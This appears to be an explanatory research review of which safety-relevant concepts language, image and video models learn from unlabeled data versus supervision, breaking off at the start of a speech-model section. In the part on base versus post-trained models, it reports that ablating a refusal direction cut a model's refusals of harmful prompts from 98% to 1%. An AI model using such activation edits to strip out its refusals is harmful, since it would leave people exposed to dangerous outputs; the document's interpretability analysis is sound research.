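# Which safety-relevant concepts models learn without labels, and which they learn from supervision

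## What does it mean for a model to have learned a concept without labels?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the first and by far the larger phase, the network learns to predict text from books, websites, code and forum threads, producing a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, people's judgments of which answers are better, and reinforcement learning. Alignment training is the part of post-training aimed at values and safety. During pretraining, nobody marks which requests are dangerous, which sentences are false or which characters are lying. Base models nevertheless develop internal activity that differs between dangerous and innocent requests, and between true and false sentences. It matters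 which safety-relevant concepts arise this way and which appear only once people supply the answers, because developers can monitor or build on a concept that pretraining already provides, while a concept that comes from supervision is limited by the quality of that supervision.

Whether a base model has learned what harm is depends on what one counts as a label and what one counts as having a concept. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their post-trained versions. A simple classifier could already separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a base model's internal activity, and post-training did not systematically make the separation easier. It did strengthen the internal push toward refusal in all 18 pairs. Before post-training, a model usually answers both kinds of request. In *How Post-Training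 Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the base model Llama-3.1-8B opened with a refusal phrase for only about a fifth of the harmful prompts it was given.

### Where the training signal comes from

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that fix its computations, so that its output moves closer to some target. In self-supervised learning the target comes out of the data itself. Next-word prediction is the plainest case. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers the penalty

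−log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it),

which is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. No annotator is involved, since the document already contains the answer. The target is simple but hard to hit without learning a good deal about the world. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution: continuing it accurately takes something like the procedure for long multiplication.

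Masked prediction hides part of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image or a stretch of audio, and trains the network to predict it from what surrounds it. Another method, common for images, makes two copies of a photograph, randomly crops or recolors them, and trains the network to represent both in nearly the same way. An additional mechanism, often a penalty for representing different photographs alike, keeps the network from representing every image the same way. People still influence what the network learns by choosing how to alter the copies. Recoloring them, for example, in effect trains the network to disregard color.

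Class labels, such as "dog" recorded by someone looking at a photograph, are explicit supervision, meaning signals that people produced for the purpose of training. Captions are an intermediate case. Someone who captioned a holiday picture was not annotating data, but still chose what was worth mentioning. Training on such pairs of images and text is called language supervision. For language models, the explicit signals come mostly in post-training, as demonstrations and preferences. Demonstrations are answers that people write for the assistant to imitate, and the model can learn from them with the same next-token penalty used in pretraining. For preferences, a rater picks one of two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. The rater can prefer a refusal to a recipe for a bomb without labeling the recipe "harmful".

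"Unlabeled" is a matter of degree. Ordinary prose, unlike raw photographs, already contains many labels, because people who write about lies and murders use the words "lie" and "murder". Some pretraining text may be even closer to supervision. Certain Qwen base models refuse at substantial rates before any instruction tuning, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) takes this as a sign that their pretraining data contains alignment-like examples. Researchers call a concept unlabeled when nobody annotated the data in order to teach it, and how confidently they can say this depends on how well they know the data.

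### Three grades of having a concept

A language model processes its input in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers take as input. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that carries information about something. A model can "have" a concept in this sense to different degrees.

A concept is *readable* if an observer can tell from the model's activations whether the concept applies. It is *steerable* if changing its representation changes the model's behavior in a way that fits the concept. It is *governing* if the model's behavior depends on it in ordinary use.

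In the Llama base model, a pattern that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts was readable and could be used to produce refusals, but it did not govern the model's behavior. Du and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding that difference to the activations on harmless prompts raised refusals from 1% to 59%. Without intervention, however, the model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and removing the pattern lowered that only to 17%.

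A concept can also be readable at one layer without determining what the model does later in the same forward pass. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a classifier that detects harmful intent at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing which later computations ran could still reverse the refusal.

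### Reading a concept and changing it

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a handful of operations on activation vectors. The simplest starts with examples of a concept and examples of its absence, and subtracts the averages:

d = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples),

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The vector d is the concept's difference-in-means direction. A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier,

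p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b shifts the cut-off, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can set w equal to d, or fit w and b to labeled examples by logistic regression, the usual statistical method. Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs,

h′ = h + λd,

with λ setting the strength and the sign. Removal (researchers also say ablation) subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction,

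h′ = h − (d̂ · h) d̂,

where d̂ is d rescaled to length 1.

A two-dimensional example illustrates all of this. Suppose true statements have the average activation (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The direction d is then (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1). A new statement produces the activation (2.8, 5), which is (0.8, 4) relative to the midpoint. The product of this with d is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 4 = 1.6, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second coordinate is far from anything seen before, but it doesn't affect the result because the two averages have the same second coordinate. Steering with λ = −1 moves the activation to (0.8, 5), on the false side. Removal leaves (0, 5). It sets the first coordinate of every other statement to 0 as well, so true and false statements no longer differ along d. Since 0 is below the false average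 of 1, removal also moves every statement past the average false statement. Erasing a direction can therefore also bias the model toward one side.

Fitting the probe by logistic regression can give a different direction. Suppose the statements also vary in formality, which shifts activations along (1, 1) by up to 1.5 steps either way, equally for true and false statements. The averages don't change, but the midpoint rule now makes mistakes, since a formal false statement can land at (2.5, 2.5). Logistic regression will instead tend toward the direction (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is exactly 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. This direction classifies the statements better but is a worse account of how the model represents truth. It equals (2, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along it makes a statement one step truer and one step less formal. The two probes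 also disagree about (2.8, 5), which the new one classifies as false because 2.8 − 5 is well below the cut-off of 1.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that how well a probe classifies does not determine how much its direction affects the model's output. In their experiments on Llama-2 models, difference-in-means probes generalized to new data about as well as other probes, but the directions they identified had more effect on the output.

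### What a successful probe proves

A probe's success alone is weak evidence that a model learned a concept without labels. Researchers supply the labels used to train the probe, so the measurement itself depends on labels. A flexible enough probe may itself learn the concept from the researchers' examples, using activations that merely preserve the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how well a probe can do by memorizing. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on random tags, giving each distinct word one of 45 tags and keeping it the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden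 layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang named the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The measure is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, gives the same formula.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because knowing a language involves a lot of memorizing, especially of word meanings, and it sees no reason to penalize a probe for that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network, which means that accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that random tags suit properties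 of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. This matters here because truth, deception and harm are mostly properties of sentences or requests. The usual substitute is to shuffle the labels across examples. When Weng and colleagues did this in their tests on reasoning models, their harmfulness probes fell to near chance.

An untrained network is a useful control. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect which words were in the input, and a probe can use this. Any accuracy the probe reaches on this network does not come from training the network.

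Neither control detects a probe that relies on a real feature of the text that happens to accompany the concept. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tracked a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, through its first 36,000 training steps. A probe for moral versus neutral sentences reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, but the sentences came in pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which can be told apart by one loaded word. In a harder set, the action stays the same and only mild words change: someone lies to her parents to protect her brother, or to humiliate him. The probe began to work on this set at around step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the easy pairs. Even the mild words leave a cue, so Reblitz-Richardson also trained the probe on three types of construction and tested it on a fourth that shared almost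 none of the contrasting words. The probe still transferred, which is much better evidence of moral learning than the 95% accuracy on the easy pairs.

A probe meant to detect truth could easily be detecting probability instead, since true sentences tend to be more likely text. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the two for statements placing cities in countries. The correlation turns negative when "not" is inserted, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They therefore tested probes on negated statements and on unrelated topics, and built a control set of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, to check that a supposed truth direction was not just a direction for plausible wording.

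Testing a probe on new material is probably the most informative control, and scores usually drop. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models. On requests from the same sources as the training examples, the AUROC was at least 0.998, and matching harmful and harmless requests for length did not change this. On requests from other sources, it fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, depending on the model. Against harmless prompts written to look harmful, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. These models were post-trained, so one would expect them to represent harm well. A near-perfect score on a single dataset therefore deserves some suspicion for any model, including a base model.

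A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that a concept can be read from the model's states, not that the model uses it, a limit Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their own result. Steering and removal can give evidence of use, but a large enough λ pushes activations into regions they never reach in normal operation, where a change in behavior may reveal little about how the model ordinarily works. One safeguard is to keep the push small and check that the model can still do other things, as Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did with a general-knowledge test while steering models along moral directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*.

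### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-in-means directions can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + … + b.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(h) is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. There are more features than dimensions in h, but nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any given input. This sparsity makes the method useful because a feature that has to account for an activation with only a few others is more likely to represent one thing, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The method is trained to reconstruct the activation itself, so it needs no human labels.

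Researchers use labels afterwards to work out what a feature stands for. Yu and colleagues compared features with difference-in-means directions, computed from labeled examples, for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and kept the features most closely aligned with them. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, had a language model summarize what the passages had in common, and had people check the summaries. For care, some features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Steering with the ten best-matched features shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the difference-in-means direction did in 17 of 20 cases. So a decomposition found without labels can yield steerable concepts, though here the researchers used labeled directions to pick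 the features.

### Selection and construction

Researchers can compare a base model with its post-trained version to ask what alignment training did to a concept. Alignment training may have changed which existing representations drive behavior (selection) or created representations the base model lacked (construction). Marks, Lindsey and Olah defend a form of the selection view. They argue that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many personas, meaning characters, human or not, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They also acknowledge that the Assistant could instead have been "learned from scratch", with representations unrelated to those of any character in the training text.

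The two views predict different measurements. Cosine similarity, in the table's first row, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Measurement | If selection is right | If construction is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the concept's direction in the base model and in the post-trained model | High | Near zero |
| Accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the post-trained one | Stays high | Falls, while a newly fitted probe succeeds |
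| Steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction | Works about as well as the model's own direction | Has little effect |
| Rebuilding the post-trained model's activations with the base model's sparse autoencoder | Small error | Large error where new features have appeared |

The probe in the second row must stay unchanged, because a newly fitted probe can succeed even if the information has moved to a new direction.

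Du and colleagues ran several of these comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results differed by concept. The base model's truth direction steered the post-trained model as well as the post-trained model's own truth direction did, but the base model's refusal direction did not transfer. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

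This evidence does not yet establish one case for each side. A base model seldom refuses, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect the content of the prompts. If so, the failed transfer was between two different concepts. Post-training might also leave the representations of harm and refusal mostly unchanged and strengthen the connection between them. That would fit the result from Weng and colleagues, who found that harm was no easier to read but the push toward refusal was stronger. Such a change counts as selection under the definition above, although the connection itself would be new.

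Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically transfer well to its post-trained version, which is further evidence for selection. Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from pretraining may be systematically easier to interpret than ones that post-training builds from scratch. If so, current tools will keep finding the inherited representations and miss the others.

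## What do image and video models learn without labels, and what do they miss?

Image and video models are a cleaner test than language models of what a network can learn without labels, because photographs contain far fewer words than prose. They learn object categories well but social relations only partly. Researchers know almost nothing about whether they learn anything about harm.

This section covers encoders, networks that turn an image or video into activations that a probe or another model can use. The best-known self-supervised encoders are DINO and its successors, which learn by matching altered copies of the same image. CLIP, the standard example of language supervision, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to match each image in a batch with its caption.

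### Object categories

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron et al., 2021) introduced DINO and reported that the network's attention maps, which show what parts of a picture it draws on, often traced the outline of the main object, even though nobody had given it outlines or object names. Such an outline separates a dog from the lawn behind it, but doesn't show whether the network groups that dog with other dogs.

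Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for such groupings in single activation dimensions. They took DINOv2, the 2023 version of DINO, and a network of the same design that had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. Both processed the same 1,000 ImageNet test photographs. For each of 768 dimensions, the researchers kept only the sign of the activation and asked how well that one bit separated a broad category, such as cats, from everything else:

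score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2,

where p is the share of cat pictures on which the dimension is positive and q is the same share for all other pictures. A useless dimension scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In DINOv2, at least one dimension passed 0.70 for 9 of 12 categories. In the label-trained network, this happened for 11 of 12. When the researchers combined fifty dimensions to tell animals from everything else, the AUROC was 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the label-trained network.

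The count of categories is weaker evidence than it looks, because some dimensions can pass by chance. Only 11 of the photographs showed flowers. If each dimension's sign were random for each photograph, about 9 of the 768 dimensions would still have the same sign on at least 10 of the 11, which is enough to pass 0.70. DINOv2 had exactly 9 such dimensions for flowers. Its result for primates is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce almost no passing dimensions for 18 photographs, whereas DINOv2 had 30. Its best primate dimension even scored slightly higher than the label-trained network's (0.819 against 0.808).

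The two networks differ in their training data as well as their training objective, although Nalagatla and colleagues write that only the objective differs. DINOv2 learned from a separate collection of 142 million images, over a hundred times as many as ImageNet contains. The label-trained network was trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the test photographs and whose categories cover most of what was tested. The gap on animals therefore can't be attributed to labels alone.

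A fairer comparison uses the same images for both models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained DINO and CLIP from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes on the two models recognized ImageNet categories about equally well (66.4% accuracy for DINO, 65.8% for CLIP). The captions helped with some finer distinctions. CLIP led by 74.7% to 54.1% on car models and 52.3% to 43.0% on bird species, although DINO was two points ahead on flowers. One plausible reason is that people who post a picture of a car often name the model, while two car models may differ only slightly in appearance.

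Liu and colleagues also searched for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to match pictures that showed the same kind of object or contained the same words, even when their styles differed, while DINO was more likely to match colors and styles. *DINOv2* (2023) shows a similar weakness. Its linear probes beat the best weakly supervised model (the category that includes caption training) on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, but did worse on sketches and on artistic renditions of the same objects. *DINOv3* (2025), which also learns purely from images, gained 10 points over its predecessor on the renditions and 6 on the sketches. Better image-only training can evidently recover some of the performance that had seemed to require captions.

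All these probes needed labeled examples to find the categories. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tried to find them without labels. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations for small patches of ImageNet photographs. They then checked whether any single feature matched each class in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had marked every region as a person, a road, a toilet and so on. They counted a class as recovered if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means the feature ranks every patch of that class above every other patch. The best type of autoencoder recovered 57.6% of the classes and the simplest type 26.4%. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation, recovered 7.9%.

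The procedure used human labels only at the end, to pick the best feature for each class and score it. The scene concepts were already present in DINOv3 as fairly separate directions. The same procedure recovered just 9.2% of the classes from Perception Encoder, a caption-trained model. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training produces representations that are easier to split into parts. They may be right, but the two encoders learned from different data, and a probe may still detect a concept that an autoencoder fails to isolate.

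Frequency also affected what the autoencoder recovered. In a second test, on photographs of fish with ten annotated body parts, it recovered 70% of the parts and did better on those that took up more of the images. A search without labels could therefore miss a safety-relevant concept such as violence, which is rare in most collections of photographs. A feature for something that seldom appears does little to reduce a sparse autoencoder's training loss.

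### Can enough images replace captions?

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between DINO and CLIP on a much larger scale, using 2 billion web images from a collection that other researchers had assembled to train CLIP models. One series of encoders learned from the images alone, using the DINOv2 method, and the other learned from the images with their captions. Both series ranged from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then attached each encoder to a language model and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The sets were divided equally among general questions, questions that need background knowledge, questions about text and charts, and questions about visual details such as spatial layout.

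| Parameters in the encoder | Average score, images only | Average score, images with captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

The image-only encoders improved with every increase in size, while the caption-trained ones barely changed. Fan and colleagues conclude that learning from images alone can match language supervision at scale. It is safer to say that the image-only encoders matched the caption-trained ones than that they beat them, since their lead at 7 billion parameters is 0.9 points and the caption-trained scores differ by 0.7 points between 3 and 5 billion parameters.

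The results also varied by type of question. On text and charts, the image-only encoder scored 23.3 to the other encoder's 36.5 at the smallest size, and 31.4 to 35.3 at the largest. It caught up overall because it had moved ahead on visual details, 61.5 to 55.4. More training narrowed the gap on text further, and the largest image-only encoder scored 39.4 on text and charts after 8 billion training images, counting repeats. The image-only encoder's weakness on text fits the smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which CLIP's one clear advantage in answering questions was a 7.5-point lead in reading text.

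What this result shows depends partly on the language model that answered the questions, Llama-3 8B Instruct. It had already been through post-training, and Fan and colleagues trained it further on a large set of questions and answers about pictures. The encoder stayed frozen, but a small connecting network and the whole language model adapted to it. In effect, the language model was an 8-billion-parameter probe trained with a great deal of supervision. Since even a probe with one hidden layer can learn a task largely by itself, a good score here shows only that the encoder preserved the relevant information in some usable form, not that "chart" or "left of" has its own direction.

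However, the language model could not make up for missing information. When the researchers attached it to the original DINOv2, the system scored 5.5 on one test of reading text in images. With the 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on web images, it scored 23.6, and after the longer training it scored 36.4. Fan and colleagues also measured how well their encoders' representations of pictures matched Llama 3.1 models' representations of their captions, without training either to work with the other. The match improved as the encoders were trained on more images. Some of the correspondence between pictures and language therefore arises before anyone trains a model to connect them.

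A second complication is that many of the images contained text. Using a small vision-language model, Fan and colleagues detected readable text in 50.3% of them. Web images include labels, signs, diagrams and screenshots. To see how much this mattered, the researchers retrained the 2-billion-parameter encoder on selected images, keeping the total number of training examples the same. Training only on images that contained text raised its score on text and charts from 26.8 to 33.2. Training only on charts, tables and documents, which were 1.3% of the collection, raised it to 40.4, higher than the 36.1 of the caption-trained encoder of the same size.

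So an encoder can learn to handle written language from pixels alone, provided that its images contain enough of it. This is good evidence that captions are unnecessary for reading text, but it also weakens the contrast between unlabeled images and language supervision, because some images include their own labels. An encoder that learned to represent poison from photographs of bottles marked "poison" would have done so with the help of words, even if no annotator had labeled the photographs.

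At any scale, image-only encoders can group similar pictures but have no names for the groups, so nobody can search their representations by typing a description, as one can with CLIP. To detect violence with such an encoder, someone would first have to supply examples of it. The parity that Fan and colleagues found may not extend to people's intentions, their feelings or the harm they do to each other, because none of the four groups of questions concerned those subjects.

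### Social meaning

Two clips of people in a kitchen can look alike even though one shows a couple cooking and the other shows someone comforting a friend. A clip of someone comforting a friend in a park looks quite different from the second kitchen clip but means nearly the same thing. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) asked whether video models organize such scenes the way people do. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants on 250 three-second clips of two people in everyday situations. For each judgment, a participant watched three clips and picked the odd one out, focusing on what the people were doing.

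The researchers measured the human similarity of two clips by how often participants left them together when both appeared. They measured a model's distance between two clips as one minus the cosine similarity of its activations for them. They then correlated the two rankings of pairs and squared the result, so R² is 1 if the model orders all pairs exactly as people do. Participants disagree with one another, so the practical ceiling is 0.213, based on the agreement between two halves of the human data. All scores come from 50 clips that the researchers held back for testing.

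| Model | What it learned from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B | Unlabeled video | 0.058 |
| DINO | Unlabeled images | 0.075 |
| VideoMAE | Unlabeled video with parts hidden | 0.087 |
| X3D-M | Video with action labels | 0.124 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.127 |
| MPNet, applied to written captions of the clips | Text | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B, tuned on caption similarities | Unlabeled video, then MPNet's judgments | 0.123 |
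| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B, tuned on human judgments | Unlabeled video, then people's judgments | 0.165 |

Before any tuning, the self-supervised encoders in the table were further from human judgments than X3D-M or CLIP. These models differ in size and training data, so the ranking is only suggestive. CLIP's score was based on seven still frames per clip, with no information about movement, so a good part of what participants judged must have been visible in a still picture. The most common activities in the clips were crying, laughing, drumming and brushing, and an encoder could do fairly well by recognizing the activity without representing any relation between the two people.

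A low R² also doesn't mean that a model lacks the information. Cosine similarity uses all of a model's activations, so if furniture and lighting account for most of the variation, they will dominate the distances even when a probe could easily detect who is comforting whom. Among the study's language models, RoBERTa, which learned by predicting masked words, scored 0.026, while MPNet, a model for comparing sentences, scored 0.134 on the same captions. Both models were given captions that contained the meaning, but MPNet arranged them more like people would.

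Garcia and Isik next tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on the judgments about the other 200 clips. They left its original weights alone and added small trainable matrices to its attention layers, amounting to under 2% of its parameters. One part of the training penalty works on a single judgment. If people grouped clips i and j and rejected clip k, the penalty is

max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2),

where d is the distance between two clips. It falls to zero once the rejected clip is at least 0.2 further away than the accepted one. A second part rewards agreement between the model's distances and the human similarities over a larger batch of clips. After tuning, R² rose from 0.058 to 0.165, about three-quarters of the ceiling and above the score of the caption embeddings. When the researchers resampled the test pairs, the gain stayed between 0.065 and 0.173 in 95% of cases.

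To test whether the model had simply learned what a caption would express, Garcia and Isik repeated the tuning with the odd one out chosen by MPNet's caption embeddings instead of by participants, keeping the other settings the same. This version scored 0.123. Tuning on caption similarities thus produced 0.065 of the 0.107 improvement gained by tuning on participants' choices, or about 61%. It could hardly have produced much more, since MPNet itself scores only 0.134. Garcia and Isik conclude that the difference between the two versions rules out caption transfer, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

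Another analysis in the study supports this. Before tuning, the video model explained 0.03 of the variance in human judgments jointly with the caption embeddings, and another 0.02 by itself. After tuning, these figures rose to 0.11 and 0.04. Most of what the model gained was therefore also in the captions. The rest appears to be something people see in the clips but leave out of a one-sentence description.

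Garcia and Isik describe social perception as a "latent property" of video models that the right supervision makes accessible. The small size of the update is weak evidence for this. V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B has about 86 million parameters, so 2% could be as many as 1.7 million adjustable numbers, compared with 24,096 training judgments. The new matrices also sit inside the attention layers, so they can change what the network computes at each stage, not just how much weight its final features receive.

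The better argument is that the tuning generalized. It improved the model's ordering of clips it had never seen. It also let linear probes predict more accurately how emotionally positive or intense a scene was, and how much one person dominated the other, even though the model had not been given ratings of any of these. Two hundred short clips are surely too few to teach a network from scratch how people interact, so much of the necessary visual knowledge must have come from pretraining. But the tuning also made that knowledge easier to extract, since the probes improved.

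One could separate the two explanations by freezing the original network and using the same judgments to learn only a linear reweighting of its activations. If this reached about 0.165, the original network would already have contained the social structure, but in a form that distances obscured. If it fell well short, the added matrices would be computing something new. Applying the full tuning to an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on pretraining.

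### Goals and relations in moving shapes

Scenes of real people offer many shortcuts, such as faces, musical instruments and toothbrushes. Researchers who study agency (acting in pursuit of a goal) often remove these shortcuts by using animated shapes. The tradition goes back to a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers readily saw social dramas in the movements of a few geometric figures. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses PHASE, a set of 500 animations in that style. Two trapezoids move around a space with walls, landmarks and circles they can push. Each trapezoid has one of 36 possible goals, such as taking a circle to a certain corner or keeping the other trapezoid away from it, and their relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial.

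People identified the relation correctly 89% of the time and the goal 78% of the time. Ying and colleagues compared them with three kinds of model. SocialGNN is a neural network that learned from labeled PHASE animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general vision-language model from 2025. The third, SIMPLE, doesn't learn from examples. It proposes a hypothesis h about the trapezoids' goals, relation and strengths, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulated positions with the observed ones:

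P(h | s) ∝ P(h) · exp(−β Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖).

Here sₜ is the observed state at time t, ŝₜ is the state simulated under the hypothesis, and β sets how heavily a mismatch counts against the hypothesis. A hypothesis gains support if trapezoids with the goals it proposes would have moved as the observed ones did.

SIMPLE came close to human accuracy in most scenarios, and both neural models did worse. When two trapezoids compete for a circle by pulling it in opposite directions, they stay close and move together, much like two that are carrying it. SocialGNN often classified these contests as cooperation and never identified the relation correctly. SIMPLE identified it correctly in 91% of cases, because the jerky movement doesn't fit a shared destination, but it identified the exact goals in only 59%, compared with 76% for people.

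SIMPLE's success shows what understanding goals can involve, but the researchers built the concept of a goal into the model. SocialGNN's failure shows that training on labels doesn't guarantee this understanding, since a network can learn to predict the labels from which shapes tend to move together. Gemini 2.5 Pro is too old for its result to be strong evidence about current models. None of the three is a self-supervised video encoder, so the study doesn't test whether a model can learn to understand goals from unlabeled video alone.

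Garcia and Isik come closer to answering that question by testing V-JEPA 2.1 on the same animations. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for 400 labeled animations and tested it on the other 100. With the original model, the classifier identified the relation correctly 55% of the time. This is a modest improvement over guessing at random among the three answers, which would be right 33% of the time, or always choosing "friendly", which would be right for 40% of the full set. After the tuning on clips of real people, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the human agreement of about 83% that they cite.

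The tuning had included no animated shapes, so the transfer is impressive. Garcia and Isik call it zero-shot, which is true only of the encoder, because the classifier learned from labeled animations. The test also covered only relations, not goals. Ying and colleagues found that their comparison models did much worse on goals than on relations. A network might tell friends from enemies by how they approach and retreat, without representing what either of them wants. V-JEPA 2.1 seems to acquire some information about social relations from unlabeled video, but neither study shows that it learns to represent goals.

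### Harmful and offensive images

Most research on harm in image encoders has studied models trained with captions. *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) used CLIP to find offensive objects, symbols and actions in ImageNet, including caged animals and a bathtub stained with blood. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting developed the method further in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022). Question 16, from a standard questionnaire for dataset publishers, is whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety.

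One study used 2,941 images of subjects such as harm, degradation and exploitation, which 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Without the neutral images, 962 bad and 712 good ones remained, so always answering "bad" would be 57% accurate. Linear probes on networks trained on ImageNet labels reached 78% to 82% accuracy, depending on how much of ImageNet the network had seen. Probes on a CLIP encoder with the same architecture reached 90.6%, and those on a newer CLIP architecture reached 96.3%. Retraining the entire label-trained network on the moral ratings raised its accuracy to at most 85%.

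Schramowski and colleagues attribute CLIP's better performance to its natural-language supervision. Captions probably helped, since people who describe pictures of cruelty tend to mention it, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of web images and texts, while the smaller ImageNet set has 1.2 million photographs of mostly ordinary objects. CLIP may have done better because it had seen far more violent images, regardless of their captions. The researchers also used different methods to read out the concept. For CLIP, they learned two artificial prompts, one for each class, and assigned each picture to the closer one. This method is about as simple as a linear probe, but it uses CLIP's text encoder, which the ImageNet networks don't have.

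The task was fairly easy because it left out the 1,267 neutral images. People had rated the remaining images as clearly good or clearly bad, and these two groups probably differ in general pleasantness as well as in morality. A probe could classify many of them correctly by distinguishing smiling faces from grim surroundings. Images of surgery would be a harder test, because surgery involves blood and open wounds but helps the patient.

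Neither study tested an encoder that had learned from images alone, and no matched test of one has been found. Existing methods would be enough to run one. Fan and colleagues trained pairs of encoders on the same 2 billion images, one with captions and one without, so researchers could fit identical probes for harm to both. The test set should include neutral images and cases like surgery. It would also help to score images with readable text separately, because an image-only encoder may have learned from warnings and headlines in its training pictures.

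The result may well differ by kind of harm. Wounds look alike across pictures, so an image-only encoder might group them as DINOv3 groups fish fins. A hateful symbol also has a recognizable shape, but its meaning comes from convention. An encoder trained without captions could learn to recognize the symbol wherever it appears, but could connect it with hatred only through whatever else tends to appear in the same photographs.

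## What do speech models learn from unlabeled audio?

Self-supervised speech models learn a good deal about both words and tone of voice, either of which can express anger or a threat. A simple classifier can read from their activations how agitated a speaker sounds, but it identifies particular emotions much less reliably outside acted recordings. There are no decisive tests of whether the models learn to recognize hostile speech or lies.

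### How the models learn

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the two most studied models, both learn by masked prediction. Text comes divided into words, but audio is continuous, so each method first needs units to predict.

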